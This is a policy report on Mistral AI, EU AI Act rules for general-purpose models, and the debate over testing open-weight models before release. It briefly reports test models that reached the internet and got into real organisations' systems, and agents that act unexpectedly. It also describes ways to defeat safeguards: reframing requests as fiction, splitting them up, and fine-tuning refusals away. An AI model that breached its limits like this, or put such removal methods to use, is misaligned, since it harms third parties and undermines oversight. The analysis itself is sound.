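# Mistral AI's stance on catastrophic-risk testing and frontier regulation

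## Mistral, catastrophic-risk testing and the EU rules for powerful models

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models and sells software built on them. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. It publishes the weights of many of its models, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, and Mistral cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. The company has opposed rules that apply to AI models rather than to how people use them.

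Both facts bear on catastrophic-risk testing, which checks whether a model could contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. A company that cannot recall a model has extra reason to test it before release, but if it also objects to model rules, it has little reason to welcome an outside demand for testing. Mistral has published so little that it is hard to establish what it tests and what pushed it to do so.

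### The company

Mensch's two co-founders came from Meta, but people outside AI research did much of the early organising. Fortune, in *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (January 2025), gives a large role to Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan. In the summer of 2022, he worried that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet, and he pitched the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page plan for an AI non-profit backed by the French state. After he joined Mensch and the two Meta engineers, the group dropped the non-profit idea and started a company. Samuelian-Werve and his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin became advisers and major shareholders, alongside Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron.

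Mistral now sells a platform for building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), a service for training custom models, its own agent called Vibe, and computing capacity. In its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company counts more than 125 large businesses as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral promises them "sovereign" AI, meaning that customers keep the data, model and hardware under their own control and never depend on one supplier's prices or plans. Open weights are a large part of that pitch, but they also mean that anyone running the model privately has control of the filters around it, and Mistral may never learn how they use it.

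Mistral releases only some of its models openly. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under a permissive open-source licence in September 2023, but offered the first Mistral Large, in February 2024, only as a paid service.

The September 2026 round raised €3 billion and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, up from €5.8 billion in 2024. Samsung Electronics led it, with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the Scaleup Europe Fund as the European Commission's. The Commission also houses the AI Office, which supervises Mistral's models, so it is now both an investor in the company and its regulator. This shows how closely Mistral is tied to the effort by European governments and companies to build and protect their own AI industry, but it is not evidence of lenient treatment. The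 term "European champion" describes Mistral's role more than its shareholders, who include the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, but also American investors such as Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst.

Mistral is a follower among the leading AI laboratories. Fortune reported in January 2025 that its open models were widely seen as an "also-ran" against Meta's, and that would-be rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. Mistral has grown a great deal since then, but in late 2026 the most capable models still come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers the closest challengers. Some European leaders have concluded that the continent should stop competing at that level. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports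 Mensch's reply that leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake". Constantin places Ursula von der Leyen on the other side of the argument, although a fund of the European Commission, which she leads, had just invested in Mistral. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

### Three kinds of test

People use "safety testing" for at least three different activities, and a company can be diligent at one while neglecting another.

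A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do in a hazardous field, whether or not it would normally refuse. For example, testers might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then set both groups the same demanding laboratory-planning task. The difference in their results is the "uplift" from the model. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, is a cheaper but less realistic way to investigate the same question.

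Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections work. Testers might send a model 500 requests for help making a nerve agent and calculate its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines. In red-teaming, they try to get around the refusals, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene from a novel or splitting it into twenty innocent-looking questions.

Ordinary content moderation deals with everyday harms and unwanted material. For example, a bank may add a filter to its website chatbot to catch insults and sexual content before customers see them. Such filtering is useful, but it gives almost no information about whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

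Confusing capabilities with safeguards is the most damaging mistake. A model may have the knowledge to answer dangerous requests even if it refuses 99% of them, or lack the knowledge to help even if it refuses none. The distinction matters more with open weights, because users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. A refusal rate measured at release then applies only to unaltered copies. Dangerous-capability tests also have limits, since testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and later modifications may add to it, but they at least address what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

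Model developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their legal duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code treats model evaluations as one commitment and protections such as refusal training and filtering as another. It also provides for independent evaluators to get access to versions of a model with minimal safety constraints, because refusals would otherwise hide the capability they are trying to measure. Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

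Industry practice fell well short of this when the Code appeared. An analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Mistral would therefore not have been unusual if it did no such testing.

Much of the pressure for such tests comes from the safety community, meaning the researchers, non-profits, funders and laboratory staff who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Mistral has a reputation for weak ties to this community, which is largely inferred from the engineers, investors, insurance executive and former minister who were around the company at its founding.

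### The two tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two sets of rules. The better-known set sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Mistral lobbied over this chapter, which applies regardless of what a model is used for.

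Every provider of a general-purpose model falls under Article 53, which has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Nothing on that list is a test for catastrophic risk. Even so, providers of open models are exempt from part of it. Under Article 53(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two documentation duties do not apply if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are all public. The copyright policy and training summary are still required. The licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model, so a model with downloadable weights but a research-only licence would have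 trouble qualifying.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page defines this, in short, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition includes catastrophic risks but is broader.

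A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

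6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the estimate counts only the active fraction, so a model that looks enormous on paper can come out lower than a smaller one. For Mistral the threshold matters only at the top of its range.

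Training compute is a crude measure of a model's danger, and the law allows for corrections. A provider can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, but it had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

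Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers plan their computing use in advance, so the two weeks can begin well before training ends.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, on top of those of the lower tier. A provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (which covers red-teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models, so a provider that publishes the weights must still do the paperwork and the testing.

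Article 55 is short and does not specify which capabilities to test or what result would be too dangerous. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail, though providers may show compliance in other ways. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, states that such codes do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that signatories complied. CSET had written in 2025 that signatories would enjoy this presumption.

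Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a full report on each systemic-risk model but publishes a summary only in limited circumstances. The lack of a public report is therefore weak evidence that a company ran no tests.

### Dates and enforcement

The duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them, and older models have longer still.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models released from this day |
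| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

The Omnibus changed none of these dates. It took effect in late July 2026, only days before enforcement began. Reports that year of a "delay to the AI Act" referred to the rules for high-risk uses, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Within the articles on general-purpose models, it changed only one paragraph, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*, also found that the model duties and the AI Office's powers kept their original schedule.

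The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

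The Act's staggered start is useful for working out why Mistral tests its models. Before August 2025, the Act placed no binding duty on Mistral to test models for systemic risk. Over the following year, the duty applied to new models above the Act's threshold, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, after that grace period had ended.

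## Mistral's case for regulating uses instead of models

Mistral began arguing against rules for AI models before the EU had agreed on any. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued much of the case himself, in statements, in interviews and under oath at a parliamentary hearing. The case consists of five independent arguments, so someone could reject the comparison of a model to a programming language and still think that Europe needs its own models.

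### A model as a programming language

In November 2023, EU negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover "foundation models", the term then in use for general-purpose models. Mensch issued a statement against the idea, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted its central passage on his blog. Mensch compared a model to an engine, which he said nobody can regulate "devoid of usage", and to the programming language C. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote. Instead, he said, governments ban the malware and strengthen networks against it. He concluded about language models that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

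The premise is that a model has no purpose until someone gives it one. If so, that person should be responsible for the result. Mensch had drawn that conclusion at a conference a month earlier. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he described Mistral's models there as "middleware" and said that the developers who build applications on them must make those applications safe.

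A regulator can check whether a hiring tool discriminates or a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, because each has a specific job. It is much less clear what "safe" means for a model that people might use for anything. Mensch called his approach a "product safety perspective" in an interview with the investment firm Redpoint, which the website Tubegraph summarises. He said models would become safer without a law regulating them, because regulators would press the makers of applications, who would then put "second order pressure" on model developers.

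Mensch's policy also implies a prediction that a model developer will test for whatever its paying customers care about. His testimony to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 fits this. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he says that Mistral works constantly on the security of the code its models write because clients ask for it.

The analogy is weakest when the user lacks knowledge. A programmer has to know how to write malware before a C compiler is any use, but a language model may supply what the user does not know. Mensch partly addresses this by describing models as offering "a higher level of abstraction" than C, which makes the difference one of degree. But each step up in abstraction lets less skilled people do more, and the worry is that a big enough step would let such people make biological weapons.

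Second-order pressure also doesn't cover misuse of downloaded weights. A bank will complain to its supplier about a chatbot that insults customers or leaks account details, because those failures cost it money. But none of the developer's customers loses money when a stranger downloads the same weights and asks for help with a pathogen. A regulator then has no application maker to press, only the developer and the stranger.

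Mensch applies the principle even when it means giving up some control. He told the inquiry that Mistral, unlike some other companies, claims no say over how the French armed forces use its products, because the state has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. In the same answer, he accepted that export controls apply to Mistral's military work, since the technology has both civilian and military uses. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology because of what it could do, before anyone has misused it, so Mistral already works under one set of rules that is not purely about uses.

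### Open weights against an oligopoly

Mensch told the same inquiry that he and his co-founders had worked for large American companies, had seen an oligopoly forming and had started Mistral to counter it. Their method was to publish model weights, which he described as a way to decentralise the technology and displace established companies.

Mistral argues that if a handful of companies hold all the capable models, they decide who gets access, at what price and for what. With open weights, nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open weights also let more people scrutinize a model, since a university laboratory can test a downloaded copy without the developer's permission and publish the results. By July 2026 Mensch was making a more commercial version of the argument. In *Mistral CEO*, Stan (2026) reports Mensch's warning to businesses that closed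 providers keep their customers' data and compete with them, and adds that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door".

All of this counts in favour of open weights, but a supplier's inability to withdraw access protects attackers as well as hospitals. Outside scrutiny may reveal a serious flaw, but the developer can fix it only in the next version. Critics connected this problem with Mistral early on. In December 2023, two days after negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act, the company released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a strong new model. *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), published on Verfassungsblog, used the release to argue for mandatory basic safety standards.

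"I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," Mensch told TIME's Will Henshall in 2024. "I only see benefits."

That may have been nearly right for the models Mistral had released by then. If so, it was because of what those models could not do, not because they were open. The claim has to be checked again for each more capable model with a dangerous-capability test, so Mistral's argument that developers should be free to publish depends on the kind of test that a law regulating models would require.

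### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Mensch has pressed this argument harder than any other in 2026. In February, after OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international agency for AI and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of advanced systems, Mensch said such warnings were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. In May, he accused an American competitor of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). In June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up.

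He claims that the catastrophic risks are speculative or exaggerated, and that the people who describe them stand to profit. These claims need different evidence.

Mensch's most concrete evidence for the first claim concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws in software. When a deputy asked whether it was as powerful as people said, Mensch answered that this ability had been rising linearly and predictably at every leading developer for six months. He said that another American company and some Chinese developers had models that did the same, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos.

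This is a reasonable argument against panic, because a steady, shared trend gives people more time to prepare than a sudden leap by one company. But the claim may overstate what the models can do, since finding a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding it first. If it does not, then Mistral, which publishes weights, has models with a serious offensive capability, and that is hard to reconcile with its view that publication carries no risk. At the hearing, Mensch responded by talking about defence. He said that Mistral helps its clients in this area and that France could not contemplate letting Mythos scan its army's code.

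The claim about motives has some support. *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Estado de Minas, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, each hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion, and that some specialists accused them of seeking publicity. Mistral's statement to AFP that September accused unnamed companies of promoting rules designed to favour them over competitors. American officials have voiced similar suspicions. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down is "purely altruistic".

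But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Some of the behaviour would also be an expensive form of marketing. OpenAI postponed its share sale over safety concerns, according to Estado de Minas, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", had no obvious product to sell.

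Mistral also asks for rules that would favour it. Its policy playbook, *European AI*, proposes that public buyers in strategic sectors prefer companies under European control. It also proposes that AI providers with revenues above €500 million submit an environmental life-cycle assessment before they can win public contracts. Mistral's head of public affairs told the May inquiry that Mistral was the first AI company to carry out such an assessment. Both proposals may be good policy, and they deserve to be judged on their merits, as do the warnings from Mistral's competitors.

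### Duties that weigh most on small firms

Understanding a legal duty takes roughly the same money and time whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so the burden is proportionally larger for a small company. Large companies can also afford more lobbyists. Mensch told the inquiry that companies compete to have each new set of rules applied favourably, and that the Americans win because they have far more people in Brussels. He said that regulation favours big companies "in technology more than elsewhere" (translated).

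Judging by his figures, Mensch's argument fits small startups better than it fits Mistral. Five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 staff, or 0.5 per cent, worked on compliance, covering data protection, copyright and the AI Act. At a company of ten, a single compliance officer would be 10 per cent of the workforce. Mensch called Mistral's compliance work tiresome but manageable, and said the real damage was to founders who look at the rules and leave for the United States.

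That complaint is fair about overlapping European rules in general, but it applies poorly to catastrophic-risk testing. The AI Act requires such testing only in its upper tier, and a company that trains models at that scale is not a start-up that regulation might scare off. Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

Regulating only uses could even leave small firms worse off. Many of the companies that build on a general-purpose model are much smaller than its developer. If all the duties fell on them, each would have to investigate a model it did not train, often without the staff to do so, and hundreds of them would repeat the same work. One thorough test by the developer costs less overall. Mensch's second-order pressure would help somewhat, since application makers could demand test results from their supplier, but a three-person company has little leverage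 over a supplier worth €21 billion.

Mistral has softened on this point more than on any other. According to Tubegraph, Mensch complained in the Redpoint interview that the AI Act began as a product-safety law until lobbying added rules for specific technologies, including forced evaluations. By March 2025 he still called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reports that he no longer considered regulation Europe's biggest problem. He named the fragmented market as a major challenge instead.

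His testimony in 2026 had the same emphasis. The main burden he described was having to set up a separate legal entity in each European country, which had meant signing hundreds of documents and opening dozens of bank accounts. The playbook, which cites sources from December 2025, asks the EU for clearer documentation duties, defined thresholds for systemic risk, and technical standards that are ready before new rules apply. It does not ask the EU to abolish the upper tier of model rules, and its position differs greatly from the claim that nothing justifies a change in the framework.

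### Models that Europe controls

Mensch expects AI to soon absorb a large share of what companies now spend on people. He told the inquiry that Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll, and that if all of Europe reaches that level within three or four years, it will spend about €1 trillion a year on AI. If Europe imports the technology, that money will pay for research elsewhere.

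The numbers are rough. Mensch admitted that an AI company adopts AI faster than others do. Later in the hearing he multiplied €10,000 a year by 400 million people and got €8 trillion instead of €4 trillion. But even a fraction of the lower figure would be an enormous trade deficit, so his argument holds despite the error. Constantin reports that in an October 2026 essay titled "Build or surrender", Mensch pointed to the €260 billion a year that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies. He also argued that the owner of a closed model sets its price, decides which uses to allow and chooses which versions stay available.

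The security premise is that a foreign government could cut off access to AI models. Mensch told the inquiry in May that this was not a theoretical question, and a month later it happened. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes how non-US users lost access to two Anthropic models without notice, after a US government directive that cited national security.

It is less clear how Europe should respond to the shutdown. An essay from the Brussels university VUB accepts that it was a serious warning but calls a top-level European model "simply impossible", mainly because the best models improve in a self-reinforcing way. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also advises Europe to put more effort into applications, but for nearly the opposite reason. It expects frontier developers to converge so quickly that none can dominate for long. These two views of the race are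 incompatible, and if Bruegel is right, catching up is at least feasible, which helps Mensch's case.

Another objection is that a model under European control may not be a good one. The Next Web raised this in June 2026 and quoted Mensch as conceding that "we do not yet own the best language models". By 8 October he was telling the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only months from catching up with the American companies, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

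Even if Mensch is right about all this, it has very little bearing on testing. Sovereignty is a good reason for European governments to buy Mistral's products, and perhaps to help it find capital and electricity. It is a reason to exempt Mistral's models from safety duties only if those duties seriously slow the company down, and Mensch has called the Act workable and its compliance costs manageable. An army that depends on a model also has more reason than most customers to know how the model can fail.

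### Agents that do unexpected things

In 2023 Mensch found nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for new rules. In May 2026 he told the inquiry that there was "a real security issue" once models execute code or take irreversible actions, and that Mistral had a dedicated security and safety team. Mistral told AFP in September that models become "powerful actors" when they have some freedom to act and access to tools, and that careless deployment of agents had already had serious consequences.

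Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the US safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He added that agents "can go and do things that you do not expect" when given "a lot of tools". He said companies therefore need systems that can contain them, that Mistral supplies its clients with monitoring tools, and that it had no plans to slow down.

He has not adopted the safety community's view. Journal du Net describes him as playing down apocalyptic risks in the October radio interview. In mid-September, as calls for a slowdown grew, he posted on X that companies that kept building their own models and AI systems would face no apocalypse. In 2023 he saw no special danger, and by 2026 he saw one in agents, but he still placed responsibility on whoever deploys the system.

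Mistral can argue that its new emphasis on containing agents does not concede that some of the risk lies in the model. A model without tools cannot break into anything. The danger appears when somebody connects it to a company's systems, and the deployer is the one who carries out all the remedies Mistral listed for AFP (suitable infrastructure, oversight and strict separation of access rights). On this reading, Mistral is applying its 2023 position to a new product.

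That defence does not quite work. When someone writes malware in C, the harm comes from the programmer's intention. When an agent does something its user did not expect, nobody intended the result, so part of the explanation must be how the model behaves. If two companies give different models the same tools and permissions, one agent may stay within its limits and the other may not. That difference comes from the models, and a developer can measure it before release. Given his remark to CNBC, Mensch therefore cannot claim that the models' behaviour is irrelevant, although he can still hold that deployers are best placed to manage the risk.

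The negligence charge creates a further difficulty for regulating uses. The incidents in the news when Mensch spoke included three that Anthropic had described in July, in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into real organisations' systems, as Constantin recounts. These incidents involved no customer deployment, so any negligence was the developer's in handling its own model. A law about uses would not cover it unless the law counted internal testing as a use.

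The concession is also limited to accidents, where the deployer wants the agent to behave and will pay for monitoring. Containment offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because a person who downloads a model to attack someone can leave the monitoring out.

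## The critics' case for testing before release

Critics who want developers to test models before release worry most about people downloading them to misuse them. Most write about open-weight developers in general, and only a few single out Mistral. They want the company that trained a model to find out what it can do before deciding whether to publish it, but few want to ban open models.

### What a downstream firm can find out

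Mensch would put the burden of testing on the companies that build applications. Critics reply that a dangerous ability is in the model's weights before any application exists, and that every product built on the model inherits it. A firm that makes a legal research assistant will check whether the assistant gets case law right. The firm has no reason to check whether the same model can fix a failed virology experiment, and it probably employs no biologist who could judge the answer.

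Thorough testing is also expensive, and a three-person start-up can't repeat what OpenAI did in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, assuming a skilled attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on biology problems, which it could use a web browser to solve, and on challenges from hacking competitions.

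The start-up also cannot fix the problems it finds, except in its own product. It can put a filter around its chatbot, but every other copy of the model stays as it was. It may even make its own copy less safe by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless.

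Outside researchers can examine open weights more thoroughly, but they get them at the same moment as the attackers.

### After the download

Mistral released its first model by posting a link to a torrent, a file that users share from their own computers. Such a file stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it, as 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explains. Hosting sites can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse but not to motivated attackers.

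In July 2026 Mistral conceded the critics' basic point by signing NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Two years earlier, Mensch had told TIME that he saw no risk in open models.

This matters more because the safeguards can be removed. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have used fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples to undo the techniques meant to make open models resist harmful retraining. In his November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards.

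A more hopeful idea is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. That figure may turn out to be wrong. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes one set of such results to the way the model's parameters were represented, and reproduces the same resistance with few resources and no filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets but saw no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology.

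Closed models have a version of this problem too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that undermined a closed model's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore not necessarily safe, and the critics' argument for testing applies to them as well. But OpenAI can shut down a fine-tuning service when it learns of an attack. An open-weight developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, so it has to test them beforehand.

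### Who pays, and who gets told

A developer that publishes a model gains users, publicity and recruits, but if somebody uses the model in an attack, victims and public services bear most of the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that AI developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. As a result, even a well-meaning company will tend to test less than the public would want.

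There is some evidence that this happens. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria for evaluating open models, and most met none. They chose the criteria themselves, and a developer that did badly was not unusual.

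The criticism aimed most directly at Mistral is about disclosure. When the company released Mistral 7B in September 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger published the model's answers to 178 prompts. They included a discussion of the benefits of ethnic cleansing and an explanation of how to kill one's wife. But Röttger told 404 Media that his biggest issue was Mistral's silence about safety. He said the company had either run no safety tests or "decided not to release them", and that if it had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model for wide use had a responsibility to be open about safety, "or lack thereof". Mistral later added a note that the model had no moderation mechanism.

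The 178 prompts are weak evidence of catastrophic risk because they tested refusals rather than capabilities, and much of what the model wrote was already online. But Röttger's argument about silence doesn't depend on them. If a developer publishes nothing about its testing, a customer cannot tell whether a model passed its tests or was never tested, and must either test it themselves or accept the unknown risk.

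Röttger left open which of the two had happened, but *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes Mistral as providing only a framework for moderating inputs "without further capability testing". The lack of published tests cannot establish that Mistral did no such testing.

The EU's Code of Practice does not fully resolve Röttger's criticism either, since the full risk reports go to the AI Office. When a draft of the Code included this arrangement, the appliedAI Institute for Europe objected that firms building on a model would have no view of its developer's decisions. This is also a problem for Mensch's theory, because he expects customers to press developers for safer models, and they can't do that well without seeing the test results.

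### Marginal risk

Most of the serious argument about open models is now about marginal risk, the additional harm a release makes possible compared with what is already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing it: identify the threat and the likely attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, find evidence of what the open model adds, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

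In their own two assessments, in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement quickly became outdated. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

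Suppose the best open model available today scores 40 out of 100 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, once testers have removed its refusals. Specialists average 60. Two companies are each about to publish a new model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals removed | 43 | 70 |
| Gain over the best open model | 3 points | 30 points |
| What an attacker could use instead | An almost equally good download | Nothing comparable to download |
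| Testing that is justified | The same comparison in each hazardous field, repeated after fine-tuning | All of that, plus trials with novices, outside reviewers and a result fixed in advance that would stop the release |

Withholding model A would protect almost nobody. Model B might still be harmless, because a good score on a written test does not mean a novice could make a weapon with its help. But nobody should publish it without checking whether it is harmless.

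The gpt-oss release was close to case A. On four outside biology tests, the maliciously trained version scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. It did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so the true gap was probably smaller. The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI but did not judge whether the company should release the weights.

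OpenAI had to do a lot of testing to learn that it was in case A. The marginal-risk argument can therefore justify stopping after a first comparison, but not skipping that comparison.

The developer's choice of comparison also matters. Tse and colleagues base the level of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets outside audits and the most intensive evaluation, one that matches them gets standard evaluations, and one well below them gets lighter checks. If the best closed model scored 95, model B might get only the lighter checks. But nobody can download the closed model, and its provider can cut off an attacker, so other open models seem a better comparison for misuse.

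Comparing each model only with the last one has another flaw. If every new open model gains three points, ten releases take the score from 40 to 70, yet each of the ten looks like model A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. A developer can guard against it by also setting a fixed limit that does not change when competitors release new models.

### Openness that depends on test results

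Under tiered release, a developer decides how widely to share a model after seeing its test results. The Centre for Future Generations would keep open access for most models. For those that cross a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, it suggests letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights.

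Tse and colleagues propose a framework with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, but only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. The developer restricts or stages the release in the yellow zone and suspends it in the red zone. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a company that publishes powerful open models. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. Mistral also staged the release of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.

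*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contains a rule that directly contradicts Mensch's position. Under this rule, a developer's declared purpose cannot lower the tier that a model's capability would otherwise place it in. A model sold for education would still go into a high tier if it could do dangerous things.

Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the developer usually ends up publishing the weights. It is a safety measure only if some result would make the developer stop.

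Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the testing to be mandatory. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he opposed a ban on open models and called for tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. The same test would be harder for an open model to pass, because testers must assume that its safeguards will be removed. That accurately reflects the risk, though Amodei's critics can also call it a competitive advantage for Anthropic.

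### Objections to lists of systemic risks

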